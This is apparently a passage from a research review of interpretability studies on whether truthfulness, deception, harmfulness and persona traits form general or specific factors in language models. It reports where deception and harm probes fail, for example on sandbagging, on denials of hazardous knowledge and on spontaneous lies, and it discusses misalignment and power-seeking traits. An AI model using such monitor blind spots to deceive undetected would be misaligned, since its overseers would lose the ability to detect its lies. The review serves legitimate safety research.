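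Computing a persona vector by averaging activations treats the trait as general. "Evil" gets one vector whether it is a single disposition or several separate habits that one prompt happens to evoke together. A researcher could test whether the trait is general by computing separate "evil" vectors for cruelty, fraud and threats and fitting a factor model to the results. Fine-tuning moves a model along the "evil" vector, which is some evidence that the vector represents more than the prompt, but the same movement would occur if the vector were a mixture of several habits.

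### Preferences across topics

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to a general factor with specific factors. The researchers repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and estimated from the choices how much it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict this estimate from the activation at the end of the task description. The probe's predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of its training.

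Gilg and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The later probes still predicted preferences well on topics they had been trained on. But when the researchers held out each of 13 topics in turn, only the first direction predicted well on the held-out topic. The later ones apparently relied on facts about particular topics. For instance, a probe can learn that a model dislikes harmful requests without learning anything that helps it rank mathematics problems.

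The first direction resembles a general factor, and the later ones resemble specific factors. The held-out topics test this, because there would be no reason to expect a probe that only averaged over the training topics to work on a new one.

The reading fails in two places. First, the second direction also tracks preferences when prompts give the model other personas. Its median correlation with each persona's preferences was 0.55, nearly the same as the first direction's 0.58, so it is topic-specific but general across personas. A bifactor model ties each specific factor to one group of items, so a model of these data would need to group items separately by topic and by persona.

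Second, the model makes nearly the same choices without the first direction. Removing it changed only 1% to 2% of choices, which is puzzling because removing a random direction changed more. But adding the first direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the probability of choosing the former task from about 0.01 to 0.99. Gilg and colleagues think the model spreads the decision over many directions, so the general factor may be a good way to control preference without being its only cause.

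### Prompted and fine-tuned personas

The probe trained on the model's normal assistant persona also worked on six prompted personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant probe predicted them at 0.24. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another's preferences, the probe did better than the similarity between the two sets of preferences would predict. The personas therefore share some part of the representation, even though their probes' directions had an average cosine of only 0.09. Hsu and colleagues' study also showed that cosines can miss structure that is visible in predictions.

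Sharing between personas nearly disappeared when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a sadistic persona into another model, Qwen 3.5 122B. The assistant probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist probe scored 0.05 at predicting the assistant's. It is unclear whether fine-tuning caused this, because most of the tests with prompted personas used a different model, Gemma, and some transfer survived fine-tuning in a smaller Llama model. But the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model fine-tuned on harmful data differs from one told to be evil. Nadaf, however, found that directions identified by prompting controlled whether fine-tuning caused misalignment.

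A general factor found with prompts may therefore be the wrong one for a model whose character came from training. A deception probe could have the same problem if researchers trained it on a different persona from the one that lies.

### The assistant persona across languages

A model's ordinary helpful character also has a direction, the "assistant axis", which Christina Lu and colleagues defined as the average activation in the model's default state minus the average while it plays other roles. Nadaf's shared directions have a cosine of about 0.57 with a similar assistant direction, but removing only the part of them unrelated to the assistant direction prevented misalignment just as well.

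Researchers had calculated the assistant axis only in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the calculation in 31 languages with Qwen3 32B to test whether the assistant direction is the same across languages. Each axis averages over 30 roles, so the study assumes a single assistant direction within each language.

The cosine between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with an average of 0.74. Noise explains little of these differences from English. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.97 and two Swahili runs 0.89, so if the English and Swahili axes were truly identical, their measured cosine should have been about 0.93. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A language model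 translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, which could have affected the rarer languages most.

Chinese is an exception, because it has plenty of text but its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. Its average cosine with the other 29 languages was 0.51, while those 29 averaged 0.79 among themselves. If the 29 loaded equally on one general factor, each would have a loading of about 0.89 and Chinese about 0.57. Only about a third of the variance along the Chinese axis would then come from that factor. Yoo and colleagues did not fit a factor model, but their 31 separately computed axes would be good data for one, with related languages as possible groups.

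The differences have a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, with a prompt that told it to play an unscrupulous character, and steered it away from the assistant persona. The model gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often when steered with each language's own axis than with the English axis. The differences cause a larger problem for safeguards that intervene when an activation falls below a set level on the axis. When the level was set from English, the model's default state fell below it in all 30 other languages, so the safeguard would treat a normal Swahili answer as a departure from the assistant persona.

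## Truthfulness, deception and harmfulness as general concepts

A deception monitor will be used on lies unlike those in its training data, so researchers train a detector on some kinds of deception and test it on others. A detector that relies on a general feature should also work on the new kinds. The same test applies to truthfulness and harmfulness. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score well below the chance value of 0.5 means the detector usually ranks negative cases above positive ones.

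### Early claims of a universal truth direction

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes trained on true and false statements about one topic also worked on other topics, which suggested that language models have a single truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier type of truth classifier failed on negated statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures with two directions, one that tracks truth regardless of wording and another that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

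In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but on negated statements the AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would produce this result, because a match makes the affirmative statement true and the negated one false. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

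Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where their two directions, one general and one reversing, each explain about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7 the reversing direction explains 38% and the general one about 10%, while in later layers the general one dominates. Their two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's computation. The task also matters. Probes separated true from false arithmetic only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts did worse on statements that took more steps to check.

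### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and specific truth directions coexist. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also tested two unusual kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt specifies a dishonest speaker, so a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation.

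Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUC on the two kinds of lie was only about 0.55. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Factual truth and honesty towards a user are different concepts, and true statements are labelled as lies in this training data, so a score below chance is unsurprising.

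A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best single-kind probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. Transfer among the five kinds of truth supports this, because each probe worked on kinds it was not trained on. The joint probe is weaker evidence, because it was trained on every kind, and a sum of unrelated directions could also work on all of them. A stricter test would leave each kind out of the joint training in turn.

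To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had five general directions. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of kinds and trained a separate probe on each kind. Each of these probes was accurate on its own kind and close to chance on the others. The result resembles a general factor with group factors and specific factors below it, although the procedure would make the directions perpendicular in any network.

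The results of a second experiment fit a bifactor model less well. When the researchers erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes, some transfers between the remaining kinds survived and others collapsed. They estimated that directions shared by three to six kinds played the largest role, in overlapping groups that a standard bifactor model does not allow.

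They also found that transfer depends almost entirely on a modified cosine between two probes' directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe must itself be accurate, so the result is partly arithmetic. But correlations between scores are also what a factor analysis starts from. With all the probes scored on one common set of texts, a researcher could fit a bifactor model to them.

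The general direction was less useful than most of the specific ones for changing behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured directions found from factual statements.

Post-training also changes how general a direction is. Probes trained on the factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A detector validated on a base model could therefore miss this kind of lie in the chat model.

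### Deception detectors on new kinds of deception

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and on two insider trading scenarios. The probe's AUC was 0.874 on one insider trading scenario but much lower on the other scenario and on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.87.

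To find out why, Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. They then trained probes on small subsets of these components. They always trained the probe weights on role play, but for the last column they used labelled examples from the test dataset to choose the components.

| Test | Ordinary probe | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
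|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

For the middle column, a language model read the texts at both ends of each component and judged, without seeing any test data, whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. The role-play data therefore contained a more general signal than the ordinary probe used. The last column is an upper bound, because using test labels to choose about 15 of 100 components also supplies information about the test.

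In the same study, the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers on the sandbagging test scored below chance when their weights were learned from role play. Some directions may therefore matter for both kinds of deception but with opposite signs.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes for Mistral Small 3.1 24B on conversations containing fabrication, omission and exaggeration. When they tested the probes on a model falsely denying that it knew how to do something hazardous, the lies usually scored as less deceptive than honest answers, with an AUC of 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one. A probe trained on examples from this test reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain information that separates these lies from honest answers.

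Most training sets also contain deception that the model was instructed to produce, whereas a monitor has to detect spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for honest and deceptive answers. Probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with 89% balanced accuracy when using the best combination of token positions.

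Identifying the kind of deception was much harder. A classifier trained on instructed examples recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though it recognised nearly all the honest answers. This is roughly the pattern to expect if instructed and spontaneous deception share a general component but differ in their specific ones. Labelling errors may also have lowered these rates, because a language model labelled the spontaneous examples and agreed with a human on only 82% to 85% of a validation sample.

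Spontaneous deception was nearly impossible to detect before the model started to answer, with a balanced accuracy of 53%. Yet directions taken from that position worked best for steering. As with truth, the best direction for detecting deception may differ from the best one for controlling it.

### One broad detector or several narrow ones

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of broad and narrow deception detectors. The researchers trained each probe to distinguish Gemma 2 9B's activations on a factual statement after an honest system prompt from its activations on the same statement after a dishonest one. The broad probe's prompts described an honest or deceptive person in general, while the narrow probes' prompts described 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. The researchers tested all the probes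 on ten other datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Broad honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best narrow probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates the advantage of narrow probes, because the researchers chose the best one after seeing its results on each dataset. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The narrow probes therefore differ in useful ways, but choosing the right one requires examples of the deception in question.

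Natarajan and colleagues also created a test set for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked among the top three on its own type's test set in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the broad probe in 12. Many probes did well on some of the test sets, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shared signal for deceptive intent. They also grouped the probes by the correlations between their scores. Six probes, including those for evasion and forgery, formed a tight group with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeiting was in a group by itself. A factor analysis of the same scores could reveal a factor that all the groups share, which clustering cannot do because it puts each probe in only one group.

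Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration did not give the best result on any of their four tests, though no single type was consistently best either. This seems to contradict the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe. The results probably differ because the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie on which it was tested, whereas the mixture contained none of the test scenarios. A broad training set helps most when it includes the deception that later occurs, and a monitor's designer cannot guarantee that it will.

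### Probes on activations and on SAE latents

Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes on activations with probes on the latents of a public SAE with 131,072 latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. They trained both kinds of probe on the same mixture of lies. To estimate a ceiling on performance, they trained further probes on half of each test dataset, reading activations after asking the model "Was your last response deceptive?" The table shows the AUC for logistic regression.

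| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE latents | Activations, ceiling | SAE latents, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE preserved nearly all the information that the probes could use, and probes on its latents failed on the same kinds of lie as probes on the activations. These failures therefore came mainly from the model's representations or the training data rather than from the SAE. Other comparisons are less favourable to SAEs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training and found an AUC of 0.912 for activations and 0.838 for SAE latents. It also cites an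 earlier comparison over 113 tasks in which SAE probes did worse in 98% of settings.

All these probes could combine many latents, so the results don't show whether any one latent represents deception. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the single best latent for each of its classification tasks. The best latent for identifying male historical figures fired on references to women. It could separate men from women by not firing on men, but it also wouldn't fire on text that mentions nobody. Other top latents had no apparent connection to their task. A high score on a dataset is therefore poor evidence that a latent represents the concept. Apparently nobody has published a deception latent's recall on each kind of deception.

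### What harmful-input probes detect

Probes for harmful requests can score almost perfectly without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests in one dataset from harmless ones in another. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on new requests from the same two datasets, but it detected only 29% of harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% in AdvBench, two other standard datasets.

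The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while changing little of the wording. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on the original HarmBench requests recognised only 21% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When a language model paraphrased these harmless requests in a different style, the probe recognised 98% of them as harmless. The probe had evidently learned the style of the dataset. Simple classifiers based on word counts were nearly as accurate on the original data, which also suggests that the task did not require an understanding of harm.

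Using the same comparison set for every probe can make harmfulness look like a single concept. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, all contrasted with harmless prompts from the same dataset. In nearly every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes, which at first looks like an extremely strong general factor.

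But subtracting the same harmless average from the average for each kind of harm can itself produce a dominant direction. Suppose the average activations for the 55 kinds of harm and for the harmless prompts were all perpendicular and equal in length. Subtracting the harmless average from each of the others would give 55 differences with pairwise cosines of 0.5, and one direction would account for 51% of their squared length. If the harmless average were 4.3 times as long as the others, the share would be 95%. A large difference in style between the harmless prompts and all the harmful ones could have that effect. The probes' accuracy also fell from 90% on new prompts from the original datasets to 65% on other datasets, so the dominant direction probably represents more than harm.

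Training on many datasets gives better results. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks of harmless chat, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and held out each one in turn. They also added a short instruction after each request asking the model to classify it. On Gemma 4 12B, this instruction raised the AUC on the held-out benchmarks from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without it.

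On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to label requests "A" or "B" improved overall detection scores about as much as asking it to use "malicious" or "benign". The instruction to classify apparently makes the activations for malicious requests from different datasets more alike. A direction that looks specific to one source under an ordinary prompt can therefore become more general under a classification prompt. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harm itself.

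### Fine-grained safety latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5 3B and labelled 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror, the largest catalogue of safety latents among these studies. To find them, they took queries about a sensitive concept and had a language model rewrite each one to omit the concept but change as little else as possible. They selected as candidates the latents that exceeded set thresholds for both recall and precision. For example, a latent that fires on 40 of 100 original queries and on 10 of their rewrites has a recall of 40% and a precision of 40/(40 + 10), or 80%.

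A language model then wrote a description of each candidate latent, based on texts where the latent fired at different strengths. To check the description, another model used it to predict where the latent would fire in new texts. In the SAE that produced the most safety latents, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.29, so the descriptions are only a rough guide.

Most descriptions of adult content latents are narrow, such as "URLs of adult websites" and "Chinese adult content titles". A few are broad, including "General adult content". But a latent could get that broad description even if narrower latents fire in its place on website addresses and Chinese titles. Researchers could check for this by using the twin queries to measure each broad latent's recall on every subcategory.

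The number of safety latents found in one layer also depended on how many latents were active at a time. It rose from 366 with 20 active to 1,160 with 200, then fell to 264 with 1,000 and none with 2,000. Weng and colleagues report that the latents' descriptions became coarser as the SAE became less sparse beyond its best setting. This could mean that broader concepts had survived or that the latents were less clear.

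Broad safety latents may be easier to find in some layers than others. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives example latents for Llama 3.1 8B that range from words such as "spying" at layer 3 to illegal activities in general at layer 15. These are selected examples, so the absence of a broad latent at one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

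### From harmful requests to harmful answers

Even a general detector of harmful requests may be the wrong monitor for a model's behaviour. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly scored this case 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe answers correctly scored it 0.069.

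The study compared probes on model activations with safety classifiers that read the text. In its main comparison, probes trained to detect harmful requests had an AUC of 0.98 on that task but only 0.83 when predicting unsafe answers. The text classifiers scored 0.90 and 0.84 on the two tasks, respectively. The activations contained better information about the coming answer, but extracting it required a probe trained to predict unsafe answers. On Llama, this probe had an AUC of 0.983 overall and 0.973 when all the requests were harmful. On three other models, its overall AUC was between 0.89 and 0.94.

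Li and colleagues also found faults in the original data that could have inflated some scores. Item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test sets. The study of the new probe removed both faults. In another scenario, answer length alone predicted the label for Llama with an AUC of 0.995, so any probe that could detect the likely length of an answer would have looked like an excellent safety monitor.

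### Telling three failures apart

When a general concept seems to be missing, the network may not represent it, the SAE may have split or absorbed it, or the labels may have tracked something other than the concept. A researcher can separate these explanations by varying the kind of deception and the style of the text independently. Each kind of deception should appear in several styles, and each deceptive text should have a matching honest version. The researcher then trains a probe on all the kinds but one and tests it on the remaining kind, first with the original style cues and then without them.

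| Explanation | Probe on a new kind, style cues present | Probe on a new kind, style cues removed | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has no general feature | Near chance | Near chance | Misses whole kinds |
| The SAE split or absorbed the feature | Works | Works | Misses whole kinds |
| The labels followed a style cue | Works | Near chance | Follows the cue, if it follows anything |

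The test on activations helps distinguish a feature missing from the model from a fault in the dictionary, and the test without style cues shows whether the result is an artefact of style. The probe needs to be trained on several kinds, because Yoo and Skapars' results show that a probe trained on one kind can miss a more general signal in its own training data. Even then, failure doesn't prove that the feature is absent. A researcher should also try several layers and prompts, and train a probe on the missing kind alone to check whether the activations contain any information about it. If a shared direction appears, removing it separately for each kind would test whether the model uses it, as in the experiment on the spelling of "short".

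None of the studies above combines all these steps. The five kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' data would be a good place to start, because probes already transfer between them. If no single SAE latent covered all five after controlling for style, the dictionary would be the likely cause.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that detectors trained on simple deception might well work on strategic deception, where a model misleads people in pursuit of its own goals, but that researchers cannot yet test whether they do. The three-way comparison needs examples that researchers can label with confidence, and these are hardest to get for strategic deception.

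## Factor analyses of behaviour across many models

Researchers who fit bifactor and higher-order models to the behaviour of AI systems treat each language model as a pupil and each benchmark or trait test as a test item. These studies can show whether language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But a general factor in such data describes how language models differ from one another, and it need not match any feature inside a single language model.

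### A general factor in benchmark scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, using 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the tests correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests.

Ilić and Gignac expected a higher-order model with four narrow abilities below a general one. The model failed because two of the narrow abilities had negative residual variances. In the higher-order equation, the part of a narrow factor that the general factor does not explain has a variance of $1 - c_k^2$, so a negative value requires a loading $c_k$ above 1, which is impossible. This probably happened because the narrow abilities overlapped too much to separate. For example, the knowledge tests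 correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with two history tests chosen to measure reading.

A bifactor model worked better. Its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the test scores, with an omega hierarchical of 0.94, so a language model's total score almost entirely reflects the general factor. But the bifactor model's better performance is weak evidence for it over the higher-order model, because the two differed in their groups as well as in how the general factor acted. The bifactor model had only one group factor, which covered knowledge and reading together. Ilić and Gignac also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, and they added one of these pairs based on the fitted model's diagnostics. They repeated the analysis on two larger samples, but these came from the same leaderboard, so this did not confirm the model on new data.

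Part of the factor's strength may come from the tests, which were all text-based and mostly long enough to be extremely reliable. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than is usual in people.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* compared factor structures more systematically, using over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. It repeatedly sampled questions, fitted six structures to each sample, and tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better.

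| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

*AI Cartography* prefers the ordinary bifactor model for its balance of fit, prediction, simplicity and interpretability. The higher-order model did almost as well, so the comparison gives little evidence on whether general ability affects answers directly or through narrower abilities. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which a model with six unrelated factors could not reproduce. That model predicted held-out data equally well, so the predictions are not evidence for a general factor.

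Because bifactor models tend to fit well whatever produced the data, *AI Cartography* also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the models. The more flexible structures could still fit well, so their good fit came partly from their flexibility. None of the six structures fully accounted for the links between questions from different benchmarks.

The specific factors seemed to capture real differences between models. Models set up for instruction following scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, and lower on the one specific to a benchmark of informal reasoning. An average over benchmarks would hide this tradeoff.

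### Model size and release date

If pupils aged six to sixteen all took the same tests, the older ones would do better on nearly everything, and a strong general factor would appear that largely tracked age. Model size could have the same effect on benchmark scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. In *AI Cartography*, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, the factor specific to a knowledge benchmark by 0.52, and the other specific factors by 0.13 at most.

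*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that such general factors are largely proxies for model size. Across 19 reasoning and language tasks, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still about as high as the average correlation between human ability tests, so size doesn't explain the whole pattern.

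Kearns proposes a model in which size helps predict the factors. It replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, but both still tracked size. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for levelling off near the top and bottom of each test. The rescaling probably caused the split, because a model with the rescaled scores but no size term gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%.

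Developers rarely publish the sizes of the newest models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The largest of three factors explained 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for this change included zero.

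A general factor that appears because large models are compared with small ones reveals little about how abilities are organised inside a model of either size. The factor could still be real, since size may well cause a general ability, as growing up does in children.

### Related models counted as independent

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate case, but many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. *AI Cartography* points out that counting them separately makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the estimated structure towards the largest families. The paper's later analysis of size adjusts for who submitted each model, but its comparison of the six structures does not.

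Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed 85% of them, many because they had similar names and the same size. The results were much the same with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models. This rules out near-copies as the main source of the general factor, but models with quite different names can be derived from the same original model.

Removing duplicates can also make a general factor look stronger. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Related models can therefore bias the result in either direction. A safer analysis would sample whole families and check whether leaving out any one family changes the loadings.

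### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something the other eight do not. A standard test for the number of factors kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks, so the four did not form a separate factor.

A predictive test gave a different impression. Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than a simple average did, explaining 81% of their variance compared with 77%. The advantage was not limited to work benchmarks, and it disappeared with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall.

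The structural test keeps a factor only if it stands out from what random data would produce, which is hard with 96 cases. A pattern too weak to pass that test can still improve prediction. If a factor analysis of deception found only one factor, that would not prove that the specific kinds of deception are unimportant. Researchers should also test whether the specific factors improve predictions for a kind left out of the analysis.

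### Factors in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory models the chance that a model passes each question, given its ability and the question's difficulty:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers estimated one ability per benchmark and then factor-analysed the abilities of the 134 models with complete data. A one-factor solution explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while a solution with three correlated factors explained 77%.

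| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard loads with the opposite sign to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench because its score rises when a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in the other two benchmarks also refuse more of these harmless ones. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels much of what they measure.

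These results make a general factor of safety unlikely. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. In a higher-order model, refusal strictness would therefore have to load at least 0.65 on the general factor, so truthfulness could load at most 0.01/0.65, or about 0.015. The true loading could be somewhat larger because of sampling error, but truthfulness and strict refusal clearly don't rise and fall together across these models.

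The three factors are less certain. Some criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. They also warn that the factor names summarise the loadings and are not validated traits. The factors line up exactly with the scoring methods in the last column of the table, so they may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same method would show how much of the structure comes from the scoring.

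### Factors in traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied many altered versions of the same model. They took three models and tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in turn, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Some of these methods did not apply to every model. A language model then scored each altered version on every trait. For the factor analysis, they used the 19 traits closest to human personality and 73 to 89 versions per original model. They found three factors, which together accounted for about half the variance:

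| Factor | Strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| First | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81 |
| Second | Agreeableness 0.88, care for the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| Third | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Hunter and colleagues measured replication with Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two columns of loadings. By convention, two factors count as the same at 0.85 or higher. Each model's factors matched the average of the other two models' factors at 0.92 or higher, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. These factors replicated much better than the p factor has. But the agreement may partly reflect shared materials, because all three models received the same trait definitions, questions and scoring. Two of the models were also the base and chat versions of one model.

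The analysis could easily have missed a general factor. The researchers used a varimax rotation, which tends to spread a general factor over several narrower ones. They also subtracted the average change for each method of altering the models, which removed whatever all the versions had in common. The result is therefore compatible with a general disposition to misbehave. A bifactor model of the same data would be a fairer test.

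Some traits did not fit the factor structure. Self-preservation loaded only −0.07 on its closest factor, although fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10 on the study's standardised scale. The loadings also don't show which trait affects which. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A factor model can't represent this difference because correlations have no direction.

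### Reliable answers to the wrong questionnaire

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item personality questionnaire written for people and designed to measure five traits. Each model answered as 100 different personas. The items did not form the five clean groups they form in people, and no factor model the researchers tried fitted acceptably.

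Reliability scores can be high even when the factor model fits poorly. With its earlier answers in context, Llama 2 had an average omega hierarchical of 0.96 across the five traits, but its average comparative fit index was only 0.49, when it should be at least 0.95. A one-factor model of each trait fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, with indices of 0.78 and 0.79. Allowing three narrower traits within each broad one raised the index to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4.

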